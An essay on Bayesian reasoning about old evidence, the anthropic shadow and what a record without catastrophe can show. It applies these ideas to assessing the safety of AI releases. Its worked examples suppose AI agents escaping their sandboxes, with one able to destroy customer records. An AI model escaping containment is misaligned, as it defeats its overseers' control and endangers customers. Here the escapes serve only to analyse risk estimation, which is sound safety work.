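You know that the universe permits life, so the number was between 11 and 20. Nine of those ten numbers go with a white ball, so you should be 90% sure that the ball is white. God's explanation alone would have left you at 50%, because ten of the twenty numbers go with each colour. To reach 90%, you also had to use the fact that life exists, even though you already knew it and could never have observed the opposite.

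The usual remedy, which Monton adopts, is to imagine that you don't yet know the evidence, and to work out what you should believe on learning it. If $P^*$ stands for your probabilities in this imagined state, your new probability for the hypothesis should be

$$P_{\text{new}}(H) = P^*(H \mid E)$$

An astronomer in 1915 could set aside the measured precession of Mercury's orbit, ask how probable it was on Einstein's theory and on Newton's, and then add it back to what they knew. This remedy is awkward when the old evidence is that you exist, because it is hard to say what someone unsure of their own existence would believe about anything else. Monton admits this but knows of no better approach.

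When you set aside a piece of evidence, you also have to set aside anything else you believe that implies it. A Christian may believe in God partly because of what the Bible says about Jesus. But if Jesus existed, the universe permits life, so she can't set aside the fact that the universe permits life and keep the Gospels. Her starting probability for God therefore has to fall, and putting the evidence back may only return it to where it was. This is why Monton thinks a reasonable person can accept the facts about fine-tuning and be no more confident in God than before.

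Juhl (2007), in *Fine-Tuning and Old Evidence*, raises a similar worry about arguments for many universes, and compares them to the argument of a prosecutor who uses the same fingerprints twice. The prosecutor first says we should take the suspect seriously because her fingerprints are on the murder weapon, and then says that, now that we do, the same fingerprints should make us even more confident of her guilt. A company can easily count a quiet year twice in the same way.

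### A danger discovered months later

In June, an engineer at an AI company reads old logs and finds that an agent got out of its sandbox in January. For a weekend, it could have destroyed every customer's records. It didn't, and nobody noticed the escape at the time. What should the company now think of its safeguards?

The harmless ending can still be evidence about the safeguards, even though everybody has known since January that the records are fine. This is the problem of old evidence again. The company should compare how likely the weekend was to end harmlessly, as of when the agent got out, if the safeguards were sound and if they were weak. What the staff knew by June doesn't affect those likelihoods. In the same way, a prisoner who slept through his failed execution and heard about it a year later should draw the same conclusion from the 144 misses as one who was awake.

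Counting cases can also help the company avoid the mistake Juhl's prosecutor makes. In a hypothetical group of 200 companies, 100 have sound safeguards and 100 have weak ones. Our company is one of the 200, and in December it has no idea which kind it is. In January, agents escape at 10 of the sound companies and 50 of the weak ones. The escapes end in disaster at 1 of those 10 sound companies and 40 of those 50 weak ones.

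| What the company takes into account | Sound companies that fit | Weak companies that fit | Probability that its safeguards are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| No disaster in January | 99 | 60 | 62% |
| An escape, whatever followed | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| An escape and no disaster | 9 | 10 | 47% |

The right answer is 47%. A company that refused to count the harmless ending would stop at 17%, which is too gloomy.

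The opposite error, which is more tempting, is to count the harmless January twice and never count the escape. The quiet month had already raised the company's confidence to 62% before the engineer opened the logs. An escape is four and a half times as likely to end harmlessly at a sound company (90%) as at a weak one (20%), and multiplying the odds by 4.5 would take the company from 62% to 88%. But the 62% already takes into account that January ended without a disaster. A company starting from there should ask only how likely the news of an escape was among companies that had no disaster. Of those, 9 of the 99 sound ones had an escape, as did 10 of the 60 weak ones. The news is therefore evidence of weak safeguards, and it lowers the probability from 62% to the same 47%.

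These figures would stay the same if any disaster bankrupted the company it struck, leaving nobody to read the logs. The 41 companies that had disasters would be gone, but 9 sound companies and 10 weak ones would still discover a harmless escape. The company would make a mistake only if it combined likelihoods that assume its own survival with the even odds it held in December. It would then get 35%, because it would have left out the evidence from its survival.

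So far the company has ignored how it learned of the escape, but under Kotzen's rule that is evidence too. Suppose 8 of the 9 sound companies would have noticed a harmless escape within days, but only 2 of the 10 weak ones would, and the rest would find it in the logs by June. Our company found out in June, which leaves 1 sound company and 8 weak ones in its position. The delay therefore lowers the probability that its safeguards are sound from about 47% (9 of 19) to about 11% (1 of 9).

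A real company can't count outcomes across 200 companies, so it has to reconstruct its December probabilities. It should do this by applying its actual standards of judgment to everything it knows except the evidence in question. Manley explains in *God and the Bayesian Conception of Evidence* why the company shouldn't ask instead what it would have thought in December if somebody had raised the possibility of such an escape. Somebody might have raised it only because there had already been warning signs, or because the person was slightly mad. Setting the evidence aside is easier for the company than for the cosmologist, because the company doesn't have to imagine that it never existed. It may have a risk assessment from December. If nobody had thought of this kind of escape, it can give the logs up to the moment of the escape to an engineer who doesn't know the outcome, and ask her how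 likely a disaster was.

People who already know the ending will find it hard to be fair, because they can invent an explanation to fit it. Manley describes how Lodovico delle Colombe, who believed that the moon was a perfect sphere, responded to Galileo's discovery that it had mountains and hollows. He proposed that a perfectly transparent crystal filled the hollows and made the surface smooth. This predicted exactly what Galileo saw through the telescope. But an invisible layer could have had many other shapes, and before Galileo's observations delle Colombe would have had no reason to pick that one. Galileo replied that he would accept the crystal if he could add invisible mountains of his own, ten times higher than the ones he had measured.

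Someone at the company will probably suggest that an unrecorded safeguard stopped the agent, or that the agent never had a goal involving customer records. Either might be true, but the company should give each explanation only the probability it deserved before anyone knew how the weekend ended, when it would have been one of many guesses about what an escaped agent might do.

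## Checking whether a record kept by survivors understates the danger

Geologists estimate how often the largest volcanoes erupt by dating the ash and collapsed craters from past eruptions. If one of those eruptions had ended human life, there would be no geologists to date it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that records like this make extinction look less likely than it is. This alleged bias is called the anthropic shadow.

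Leslie's prisoner could reason only from the fact that he was alive. A species that has lived through many dangers also has a count of them, but that count may understate the risk. Suppose the record shows ten eruptions in 100 generations. The survivors could conclude that an eruption comes about once in ten generations. Or they could assume that the true rate is higher, because a world with more eruptions would probably have no survivors to count them.

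### The argument for a shadow

The simplest model that Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom use has a single supervolcanic eruption, which may or may not have happened in some past period. Let $p$ be the chance that it happened and $q$ the chance that humanity would survive it. People who are alive afterwards have one of two histories. Either there was no eruption, which has a probability of $1-p$, or there was one and they lived through it, which has a probability of $pq$. For them, the probability that it happened is therefore

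$$P(\text{eruption} \mid \text{alive}) = \frac{pq}{1 - p + pq}$$

If $p$ is 50% and $q$ is 10%, this is 1 in 11, or about 9%. The true chance was 5.5 times as high. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that survivors who rely on their history will underestimate the danger by that factor, which grows without limit as eruptions become deadlier. For events that would certainly kill everyone, they say "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

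Ćirković and colleagues expect the bias to affect dangers that could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, that remain uncertain, and that we know mainly from traces on Earth, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. The bias matters less for a collision with a black hole, because astronomers can estimate the probability of one by looking at the sky. They also reject a well-known argument about particle accelerators. The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that accelerators are very unlikely to destroy the planet, because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and the Moon for about 4.5 billion years at far higher energies than any accelerator could reach. Ćirković and colleagues say this should give us no comfort, since nobody would be here to make the argument if cosmic rays had destroyed the Earth.

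They also plot the sizes of known impact craters against their ages, and point out that very large recent craters are missing. If an object 100 kilometres wide had hit the Earth in the last million years, we would not be here. But the gap doesn't need a special explanation, because if such objects arrived once every 100 million years, any given million years would have a 99% chance of containing none.

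In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) had made a similar claim about space. They argued that life's survival on Earth for nearly four billion years doesn't rule out that a catastrophe typically sterilises each region of space every 10,000 years, because ours could have been extremely lucky. The hardest catastrophe to rule out is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state. It would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming or observe that it had happened elsewhere.

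Tegmark and Bostrom sought evidence that didn't depend on our survival by looking at when the Earth formed. If vacuum decay were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before the decay reached them. The Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. From this they conclude, with 99.9% confidence, that such catastrophes strike a given place less than about once in a billion years. The limit doesn't cover dangers that people create with new technologies.

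In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used humanity's survival as evidence, then checked how badly the anthropic shadow might distort the result. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If a species faces a constant natural extinction rate of $\mu$ per year, its chance of lasting $t$ years is $e^{-\mu t}$. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 per year, humanity would have had about a one in a million chance of lasting this long, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been about 1 in 10, so the true rate is probably below that too.

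A species can study its own past only once it has become clever enough. Developing that ability may take so long that any species that has it is bound to find a long past. In one of the paper's four models, the ability arrives through a single lucky step, and even if that step is extremely slow, the bias raises the limits by less than a factor of two. The effect is small because, if extinction usually came within 1,000 years, the few species that developed the ability in time would have done so unusually fast, and they would find only about 1,000 years behind them, not 200,000.

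The exception is a model in which the ability always takes the same amount of time to develop. If it took exactly 200,000 years, every species able to look back would find at least 200,000 years of survival, however dangerous its world was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this model implausible. Artwork and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, which suggests that the timing wasn't fixed. They therefore accepted that there could be a shadow, but found that it probably made little difference.

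### From a coin to a supervolcano

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that there is nothing to correct for, even in principle. In Thomas's main case, Supervolcano, each generation has one Earthling. Before each generation, a supervolcano erupts with probability $p$, and life survives each eruption with probability $q$. Jack is the $n$th Earthling. He knows $q$ but not $p$, and he can tell from the rocks that eruptions came before a fraction $f$ of the generations so far. Thomas claims that if $n$ is large, Jack should be confident that $p$ is close to $f$, just as if he had flipped a coin many times and counted the heads. Three simpler cases, starting with the coin, show why.

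In Ordinary Coin, Jacob wants to know how biased a coin is. He flips it $n$ times and gets $k$ heads. If the coin lands heads with a chance $p$, the probability of this result is

$$P(k \mid p) = \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

This is highest when $p$ equals $k/n$, the fraction of heads he saw, and the peak gets narrower as he flips more. With enough flips, he can be confident that the coin's bias is close to that fraction, unless he had ruled it out beforehand.

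In Barking Dog, Jacob's dog Gemma watches the coin tosses. Each time she sees heads, she has a $1-q$ chance of barking, but she stays quiet throughout. Jacob counted the heads himself, so her silence gives him no further evidence about the coin's bias. Given $k$ heads, the chance that she never barks is $q^k$, whatever the bias. If he had been in another room, her silence would have suggested that there were few heads.

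The Martians replaces the coin with the volcano. Jill lives on Mars, where there are no eruptions, and studies the history of Earth. An eruption corresponds to heads and a fatal eruption to a bark, so Jill can do Jacob's calculation. Unlike in Jacob's case, the number of people who ever live depends on the outcome. Thomas argues that this difference doesn't matter, and this is the most disputed step in the argument.

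Jill, unlike Jack, could have discovered that an eruption had ended life on Earth. But suppose they talk by radio and share everything they know, including the history of the eruptions and the fact that Jack is the $n$th Earthling. Their knowledge then differs only in that he knows "I am Jack" and she knows "I am Jill". Neither of these is more probable at one eruption rate than at another, so Jack should give the same estimate as Jill. Their case is like that of the prisoner and the woman on the prison wall, except that Jack and Jill also have a count of past eruptions to explain.

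This applies even if every eruption is fatal. Jack's record then can't contain any eruptions, and Ćirković and colleagues would say that he can learn nothing from it about how likely they are. Thomas compares him to someone who sees a coin land tails 1,000 times in a row. That person should conclude that the chance of heads is close to zero. The true chance is probably a little above zero, because it can't be below, but this has nothing to do with anybody's survival.

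### How the two effects cancel

The calculation behind the factor of 5.5 is correct, so Thomas has to explain why it doesn't justify raising the estimate. Thomas argues that two effects cancel. Life having lasted so long is evidence that deadly events are rare, but if you take survival for granted, the observed count is evidence for a true rate well above the observed one. Taken together, the whole record supports a rate close to the observed one.

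In symbols, this is Kotzen's rule from the discussion of fishing nets. The survivors have to explain both the count $k$ and the fact that they are alive:

$$P(k, \text{alive} \mid p) = P(k \mid \text{alive}, p) \times P(\text{alive} \mid p)$$

The argument for a shadow uses only the first factor on the right.

Suppose Jack finds ten eruptions in 100 generations, and life had only a 10% chance of surviving each one. If he takes survival for granted, the rate that best fits the count is

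$$\frac{f}{q + (1-q)f} = \frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1} \approx 53\%$$

At that rate, the few worlds that survived 100 generations would average about ten eruptions each, because almost all worlds with many more would be dead. So far this supports the idea that a survivor's record understates the danger, but surviving 100 generations at that rate would have been extremely unlikely.

| Chance of an eruption per generation | Chance of surviving 100 generations | Chance of ten eruptions, given survival | Chance of both |
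|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 100 | $1.7 \times 10^{-10}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{-12}$ |
| 10% | 8 in 100,000 | $1.6 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{-11}$ |
| 20% | $2.4 \times 10^{-9}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{-4}$ | $3.4 \times 10^{-13}$ |
| 53% | $1.3 \times 10^{-28}$ | 0.13 | $1.8 \times 10^{-29}$ |

If we take Jack's survival as given, the ten eruptions favour a rate of 53% over one of 10% by about 800,000 to 1. But his survival itself favours 10% over 53% by about $6 \times 10^{23}$ to 1, so the whole record strongly favours 10%. The last column peaks at exactly 10%, as it would for a coin that landed heads ten times in 100 flips. All the numbers in that column are tiny because Jack was very lucky to survive ten such eruptions, but he needed the same luck whatever the rate was, so it doesn't help him choose between rates.

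Survivors on dangerous planets can underestimate the danger. Suppose there are a million dangerous planets, where the chance of an eruption is 1 in 2 per generation, and a million quiet ones, where it is 1 in 11. Life again has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. After 11 generations, about 1,400 of the dangerous planets still have life, and their inhabitants have seen one eruption on average. If they took one eruption in 11 generations as the true rate, they would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5, as Ćirković and colleagues calculated.

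People have seen exactly one eruption in 11 generations on about 540 dangerous planets and about 38,600 quiet ones. Someone with that record who doesn't know which kind of planet they are on should therefore be about 99% sure it is quiet. Survivors on dangerous planets do tend to underestimate the danger, but they are a very small share of all survivors.

This example assumes that the two kinds of planet were equally common at first. If dangerous planets had been 100 times as common, they would outnumber the quiet ones even among planets with this record. A short record can't outweigh strong prior evidence of danger, although a longer one could.

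Thomas describes the mistake as base-rate neglect, which is familiar from medicine. A negative test can be strong evidence that a patient is healthy, but if she was almost certainly ill before the test, she may still be more likely ill than healthy. Similarly, the count of eruptions raises Jack's estimate, but survival had already made it very low.

Ćirković and colleagues come close to this result themselves. A more general version of their model includes a formula for the combined probability of surviving and seeing a given number of disasters. That probability is highest when the true rate equals the observed rate, however deadly you assume each disaster to be.

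Thomas finds the same omission in the other two papers. To test for bias, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assumed that humans would survive long enough to study their past, then asked what a 200,000-year record added. But surviving that long is itself evidence that the extinction rate, $\mu$, is low. Once we include that evidence, the likelihood is $e^{-\mu t}$ times the chance that humans who last $t$ years will have learned to study their past by then. That chance doesn't depend on $\mu$, so it cancels when we compare extinction rates. The original limit of 1 in 14,000 therefore needs no correction, even if becoming a scientific species always takes exactly 200,000 years.

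From the roughly 13.7 billion years our region of space has lasted, Thomas calculates at 95% confidence that vacuum decay catastrophes are at least 4.5 billion years apart on average. Tegmark and Bostrom's method, which sets our survival aside, gave a minimum of 2.5 billion years at the same confidence level, making space look more dangerous than the evidence suggests. Hut and Rees's argument also regains its force, because the Earth's survival is evidence that cosmic rays don't destroy planets.

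### Testing the replies

Some writers on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good, defend the view that a record kept by survivors understates the danger. One post, *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, responds to people who dismiss current warnings of extinction, most often about AI, because every earlier prediction of the end of the world has failed. The post argues that we could only ever have seen such predictions fail, so their failure doesn't tell us whether the people who made them were good at judging the danger.

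Thomas's argument implies that the failed predictions do count against the preachers. If each of ten predictions had an independent one in two chance of coming true, humanity would survive all ten only once in 1,024 times. The post also mentions a better reply to the sceptics, that a warning about AI may rest on quite different evidence. The failure of ten prophecies based on scripture is much weaker evidence against a warning based on what AI systems can do than against another prophecy based on scripture.

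In the comments, the post's author defends the shadow with another example. Many people flip coins to estimate how biased the coins are, and an assassin kills everyone who is about to get more heads than they should. If you survive and know about the assassin, you know that your count of heads is probably too low.

This is correct, but the assassin differs from the volcano in one important way. The assassin compares your number of heads with the coin's true bias, so you can learn something about the bias from your survival that you couldn't learn from the count. If you got 40 heads in 100 flips and are still alive, the true chance of heads must be at least 40%. With a volcano, once you know how many eruptions there were, your chance of having survived them doesn't depend on the true rate. A real shadow would require a danger like the assassin, where your chance of surviving a given count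 does depend on the true rate.

*Against Anthropic Shadow* (Crisford, 2022) tests the idea that survivors learn nothing from their survival by asking what they would do next. Suppose you have two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger on yourself and survive. Now you must do it again with either gun. If you have learned nothing, you have no reason to prefer the gun you just used, and might as well switch. But planning from the start to switch gives you only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving both rounds, because you will use the dangerous gun once, while planning to keep the same gun gives you about a 50% chance.

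The commenter Jonas Moss held much the same position as Sober did in 2004, but gave it up after discussing the two guns with Crisford. The problem was that someone who reasons this way takes survival for granted when learning from the first shot, but not when deciding whether to risk a second.

Rose's (2024) forum post *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, named after Thomas's paper, drew another objection about decisions, from Will Howard. He imagined Jack drawing balls from a jar and putting each one back, in a game where a red ball kills him. If Jack survives many rounds, he has to choose between drawing once more and accepting a fixed 10% chance of death. He can have seen only green balls, so he will think the jar is safe and always choose to draw, even if 20% of the balls are red. Howard concluded that Jack would do better to ignore his record and keep his original estimate. Jill, who plays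 a version in which red balls drawn before the choice are harmless, could safely learn from her record.

Suppose 2,000 Jacks each get a jar, 1,000 with 5% red balls and 1,000 with 20%, and none of them knows which kind he has. The average is 12.5%, so a Jack who keeps his original estimate will prefer the fixed 10% risk. After 20 rounds, about 358 Jacks with the safer jars and about 12 with the more dangerous ones are alive. About 37 of these survivors will die if they all take the fixed risk, compared with about 20 if they all draw again. The record misleads the 12, but the Jacks as a group are much better off learning from it. Howard wrote a simulation of the game and withdrew the objection.

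### Whether the number of observers matters

The difficult step in Thomas's chain was from Jacob and his dog to Jill. An eruption that kills everyone reduces the number of people who will ever live, while a barking dog presumably does not. Some philosophers think this number affects what we should believe, usually by one of two rules. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if a world were picked by chance and you were then picked at random from the people in it. Under the self-indication assumption, you also weight each world in proportion to the number of people it contains.

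Taylor (2023) applies both rules to the Cold War in *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*. Suppose a cold war had either a 99% or a 10% chance of causing extinction, depending on facts about human nature and politics. One billion people live before it and, if humanity survives, another billion live after it. Somebody born afterwards wants to know which kind of world they live in. Humanity's chance of surviving was 1% in the first kind and 90% in the second, so if both were equally likely at the start, the odds are 90 to 1 in favour of the safer world. Both rules give this answer because any world in which people live after the cold war contains two billion people, so population size gives no reason to favour either kind.

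The rules can disagree if there are several inhabited planets. In the discussion under Rose's post, Lukas Finnveden worked out a case with two planets and two periods, in which the chance of extinction after the first period is initially equally likely to be 50% or 10%. For someone alive in the second period, the probability that the risk was 50% falls to about 36% under the self-indication assumption and about 39% under the self-sampling assumption. Under a full anthropic shadow, that probability would stay at 50%, because survivors could learn nothing about the risk from having survived.

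Another commenter, posting as trammell, pointed out that even the remaining gap comes from the doomsday argument rather than from a shadow. The doomsday argument is that a random person from all of history is more likely to live this early if history is short. Treating yourself as such a person makes worlds that end early somewhat more probable, but it would do the same for Jill on Mars, whose own survival was never in doubt.

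Crisford did find a way to get the full shadow, but it requires two assumptions. The first is that a very large number of planets are inhabited. The second is that you should think of yourself as a random member of one group, the observers who live at the same point in their planet's history as you do. Some observers are then sure to reach that point, however dangerous planets are, so it isn't surprising that you are one of them. But it is hard to see why you should compare yourself only with those observers, or what the "same point" would mean for aliens. It could be the same number of years since the planet formed, since life began or since somebody first used language. Crisford also quotes Bostrom, who co-wrote the original paper on the shadow, as saying elsewhere that arguments this sensitive to the choice of group are not scientifically rigorous.

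Thomas doesn't rely on either rule. The chain rests on the principle that if you know an event's chance, your confidence that it will happen should normally match that chance. If a coin lands heads half the time, you should be 50% confident that it will land heads, and Jacob shouldn't have to work out how his flips will affect the future population before he can measure its bias. Philosophers dispute this principle when the population is at stake. But the two most popular alternatives make little or no difference in these examples, and a rule that makes a large difference seems to need a very peculiar group of observers.

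### What the count says about the next generation

Jack's estimate should frighten him, because the record is a fair guide to how often eruptions happen. If the chance of an eruption is 10% per generation and nine eruptions in ten are fatal, life has a 9% chance of ending before the next generation and only about a 39% chance of lasting another ten. The ten eruptions he knows about were close calls, and his ancestors' survival doesn't make the next one less deadly.

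An AI company can treat its own close calls the same way. Suppose agents escaped from their sandboxes in 10 of its last 100 tests, and each escape had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that would have destroyed the company and its records. The company should expect about a 10% chance of an escape in the next test, and so about a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. It has no reason to raise the 10% to account for catastrophes that would have left nobody to count the escapes, or to lower it because none of the ten escapes caused a catastrophe.

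This assumes, like Supervolcano, that we know the chance of surviving each event and that events occur at a constant rate. Even for volcanoes, the first assumption is doubtful. The Toba eruption in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago may have come close to killing everybody. Ćirković and colleagues cite an estimate that it left only about 1,000 people alive, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point to evidence that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it. If researchers can't agree on how close Toba came to killing everybody, an AI company will find it hard to defend a figure of 1% for an escaped agent. The second assumption is doubtful for AI too, because the company's next test will probably involve a more capable model than any of its last hundred tests.

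## Working out how much a record without catastrophe can show

A company that has had ten escapes in 100 tests can estimate how often agents escape by dividing ten by 100. The same method doesn't work for a company that has made 40 releases without a catastrophe, because it gives a risk of zero, which nobody should believe.

Suppose every release carried the same risk $p$ of a catastrophe, independently of the others, and the company would have noticed one. The chance of 40 clean releases is then $(1-p)^{40}$. If the risk per release was 20%, this chance is about 1 in 7,500, so the true risk was almost certainly lower. If it was 2%, the chance is about 45%, so a clean record would not be surprising.

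Statisticians usually draw the line at the risk that would have given so clean a record only a 5% chance. For $n$ releases:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

With 40 releases, $p$ is 7.2%, and the company can exclude any higher risk "with 95% confidence". This doesn't mean that the risk has a 95% probability of being below 7.2%, because that probability also depends on what the company had reason to believe before the first release.

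For more than about 30 releases, you can divide 3 by the number of releases instead of using the formula, which here gives 7.5%. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons because those who had taken up keyhole operations were reporting series with no deaths. A surgeon with no deaths in 40 such operations could still have an underlying death rate of one in 14.

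Forty clean releases are good evidence against a very high risk, but they barely distinguish a low risk from a very low one. If the risk of catastrophe was 0.1% per release, the company had a 96% chance of a clean record. If it was 1%, the chance was 67%. The likelihood ratio is about 1.4, so someone who initially thought the two risks equally likely would now give the lower one a probability of 59%. Even if the releases had carried no risk, the ratio against a 1% risk would be only 1.5, which is the highest it can be.

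About 300 clean releases would raise the ratio from 1.4 to 15, but the company would need about 30,000 to exclude a risk above 1 in 10,000. At ten releases a year, that would take 3,000 years.

The 95% bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate. Suppose an old design has failed in 10 of 200 uses, and a new one has not failed in 40. A cautious regulator who compares the old design's 5% failure rate with the new design's upper bound of 7% will keep the design that is known to fail. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that conservative bounds can lead to bad decisions like this one, and says it is "better to be candid than conservative". The candid approach is to put everything you know into the starting probabilities, then use the whole range of risks that remain plausible rather than the bound alone.

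### Laplace's rule

The best-known way to get a single estimate from a run of zeros is Laplace's rule of succession. As Zabell (1989) sets it out, the rule assumes that the trials are independent and that every possible value of the risk was equally likely at the start. After $n$ trials without a catastrophe, the probability of one on the next trial is

$$\frac{1}{n+2}$$

After 40 clean releases, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next one ends in catastrophe at 1 in 42, or 2.4%. But before any releases, the rule puts that chance at 1 in 2. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* argues that the rule therefore tends to overestimate the chance of anything unprecedented. Few people would have given the company's first release an even chance of ending in catastrophe, and anyone who started with a lower estimate should also end up below 2.4%.

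Laplace's rule also depends on what counts as a trial, a problem that Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* addresses. Suppose the 40 releases took four years. The rule puts the chance of catastrophe in the first year at 50% if each year is a trial, and at 99.7% if each day is. After four clean years, the two versions nearly agree about the fifth, at 17% and 20%, because the record by then outweighs most of the difference in the assumptions. The choice of trial is arbitrary, and it matters most for new technologies, which have no such record and are where people most want to use the rule.

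### What software engineers concluded

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. Regulators wanted catastrophic failures of critical systems to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how anyone could know that software met this target.

They began with the best news that testing can bring, which is that the software ran for a time $t_0$ and never failed. An observer who starts with no useful opinion about the failure rate should then put the chance of a further time $t$ without failure at

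$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After software has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. To have an even chance of a billion hours without failure, you would first have to watch it run for a billion, which would take one computer about 114,000 years. Strong prior beliefs could make up for a shorter test, but somebody who tests for 1,000 hours and concludes that the software will probably last a million must more or less have believed it already.

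Littlewood and Strigini also applied Laplace's rule to development methods, to see whether a good method could justify such a belief. If a method has produced five very reliable systems out of five, the chance that the sixth will be as good is 6 in 7. They thought even this was probably optimistic, because the sixth system is seldom similar enough to the first five. Better mathematics could not make up for the missing evidence.

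*"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* (2011) judged that the original paper's basic message still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but the main doubt then was whether the simulation and the program that checked its results could be trusted. The 2011 paper also objected that readers kept attributing to the original a fixed numerical limit on what anyone could demonstrate. The original had set none, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

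A clean record can show much more when people already have good reasons for confidence. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) considers a safety analysis that puts the risk of a mishap at 1 in 10 million per mission. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the analysis is right, and that otherwise the risk is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then about 1 in 1,000, almost all of it from the possibility that the analysis is wrong. Forty clean missions would reduce it only to about 7 in 10,000. But 500 would reduce it to about 7 in a million, because a system with a risk of 1 in 100 would rarely survive that many. Testing the analysis takes far fewer missions than demonstrating such a low risk from the record alone.

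*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) uses this idea to decide how fast to expand the use of a new system, with self-driving vehicles as the example. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a vehicle's software has no dangerous fault. In case it does have one, they assume the worst kind for their prediction, rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to appear soon. Even on that assumption, after a year without a mishap they can be about 94% confident of five more years without one at the same level of use.

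Their confidence still comes mostly from the 90%. To be 95% confident of a clean period as long as the past one, the engineers need to have been 82% sure of the software beforehand. For a period 100 times as long, they need to have been 95% sure, so the record has added almost nothing. A clean record also covers less future time when the fleet is growing, because later years contain more driving. If the number of vehicles rises at a steady rate, a clean year that would cover five more years if the fleet stayed the same size covers only about a year and a half. The same applies to an AI model that gains users every month.

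American drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles. Bishop and colleagues cite a calculation that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it matches this rate. A developer who was already 90% sure that its cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers would still need 69 million miles.

### When the next system is different

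All these calculations assume that the future will resemble the past. Bishop and colleagues say that their model is certain to hold only if neither the vehicle nor its use changes. Under IEC 61508, an international safety standard, a record of past use counts only if it comes from an identical system under identical conditions.

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, think this goes too far, since small changes seldom ruin a system. Their method lets engineers apply an old record to a new version if they can argue that the new version is no worse, and it discounts the record for the chance that the argument is wrong. Adding an independent safety monitor to an otherwise unchanged system is a good basis for such an argument. Fixing a bug is a weaker one, because fixes sometimes introduce new bugs. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing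 Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes later work that also relies on assuming improvement.

The argument from a record without catastrophe is hard to make for a new AI model. The model may follow instructions better than its predecessor and still be more dangerous, because it can do more and people trust it with more. If it misbehaves half as often per task, but people give it four times as many tasks in which misbehaviour could be catastrophic, the risk doubles.

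If the risk doubles with every generation, we can learn very little about the next release from past ones. If each generation has one release and the first carries 1 unit of risk, the first eight carry 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 units, for a total of 255. The ninth carries 256, about as much as the first eight combined, so surviving those eight is about as informative as surviving one release as risky as the ninth.

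The company's 40 releases might have come in eight generations of five. The table gives the highest risk for the next release, the first of the ninth generation, that the clean record leaves open at 95% confidence. (Strictly, it is the underlying rate of catastrophes that changes, since a probability can't keep doubling past 100%.)

| How the danger changes with each generation | Highest risk for the next release that the record can't exclude |
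|---|---|
| Halves | 0.1% |
| Stays the same | 7% |
| Rises by half | 27% |
| Doubles | 45% |

The 45% in the last row is an upper bound on the chance that the next release ends in catastrophe, not an estimate of it. There may be excellent reasons to think the risk is far lower, but they have to come from evidence other than the record. The company also can't tell from the record which row it is in, because a company with a tiny initial risk would probably have had 40 clean releases in all four cases.

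The first row matters as much as the last. If safeguards improve faster than the dangers grow, the old record makes the next release look riskier than it is. Much of the public argument about AI's record is in effect about which row describes our situation.

### Failed warnings and improving models

*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* responds to Ryan Briggs's argument from failed predictions. In the comments on that post, Briggs adds that warnings about AI resemble messianic prophecies in modern secular form, which would be an exceptional coincidence if they were unrelated. Briggs credits Jason Wagner with another reading, that the danger may be real but so strange that people describe it with stories they already know. On that reading, the resemblance comes from how people describe the danger and doesn't settle whether it is real.

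A narrower version of Briggs's argument concerns AI alone. People worried about one generation of models, and it turned out to be safe enough. The same happened with the next generation. On this argument, we should by now discount the worry.

Defenders of caution reply that, by the same reasoning, we would have to conclude that a new drug is harmless at every dose because the patient has stayed healthy so far. A doctor who raises the dose step by step may worry at every step, and each warning will look like a false alarm until the dose becomes dangerous.

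The reply is right about the next step, but the failed warnings are still some evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that one of the next ten generations of AI will cause the first catastrophe, with each generation equally likely to do so, and a 10% chance that none will. The table shows how that person's estimates change as the generations pass safely.

| Safe generations so far | Probability that one of the ten is catastrophic | Probability that the next one is |
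|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% |
| 5 | 82% | 16% |
| 9 | 47% | 47% |

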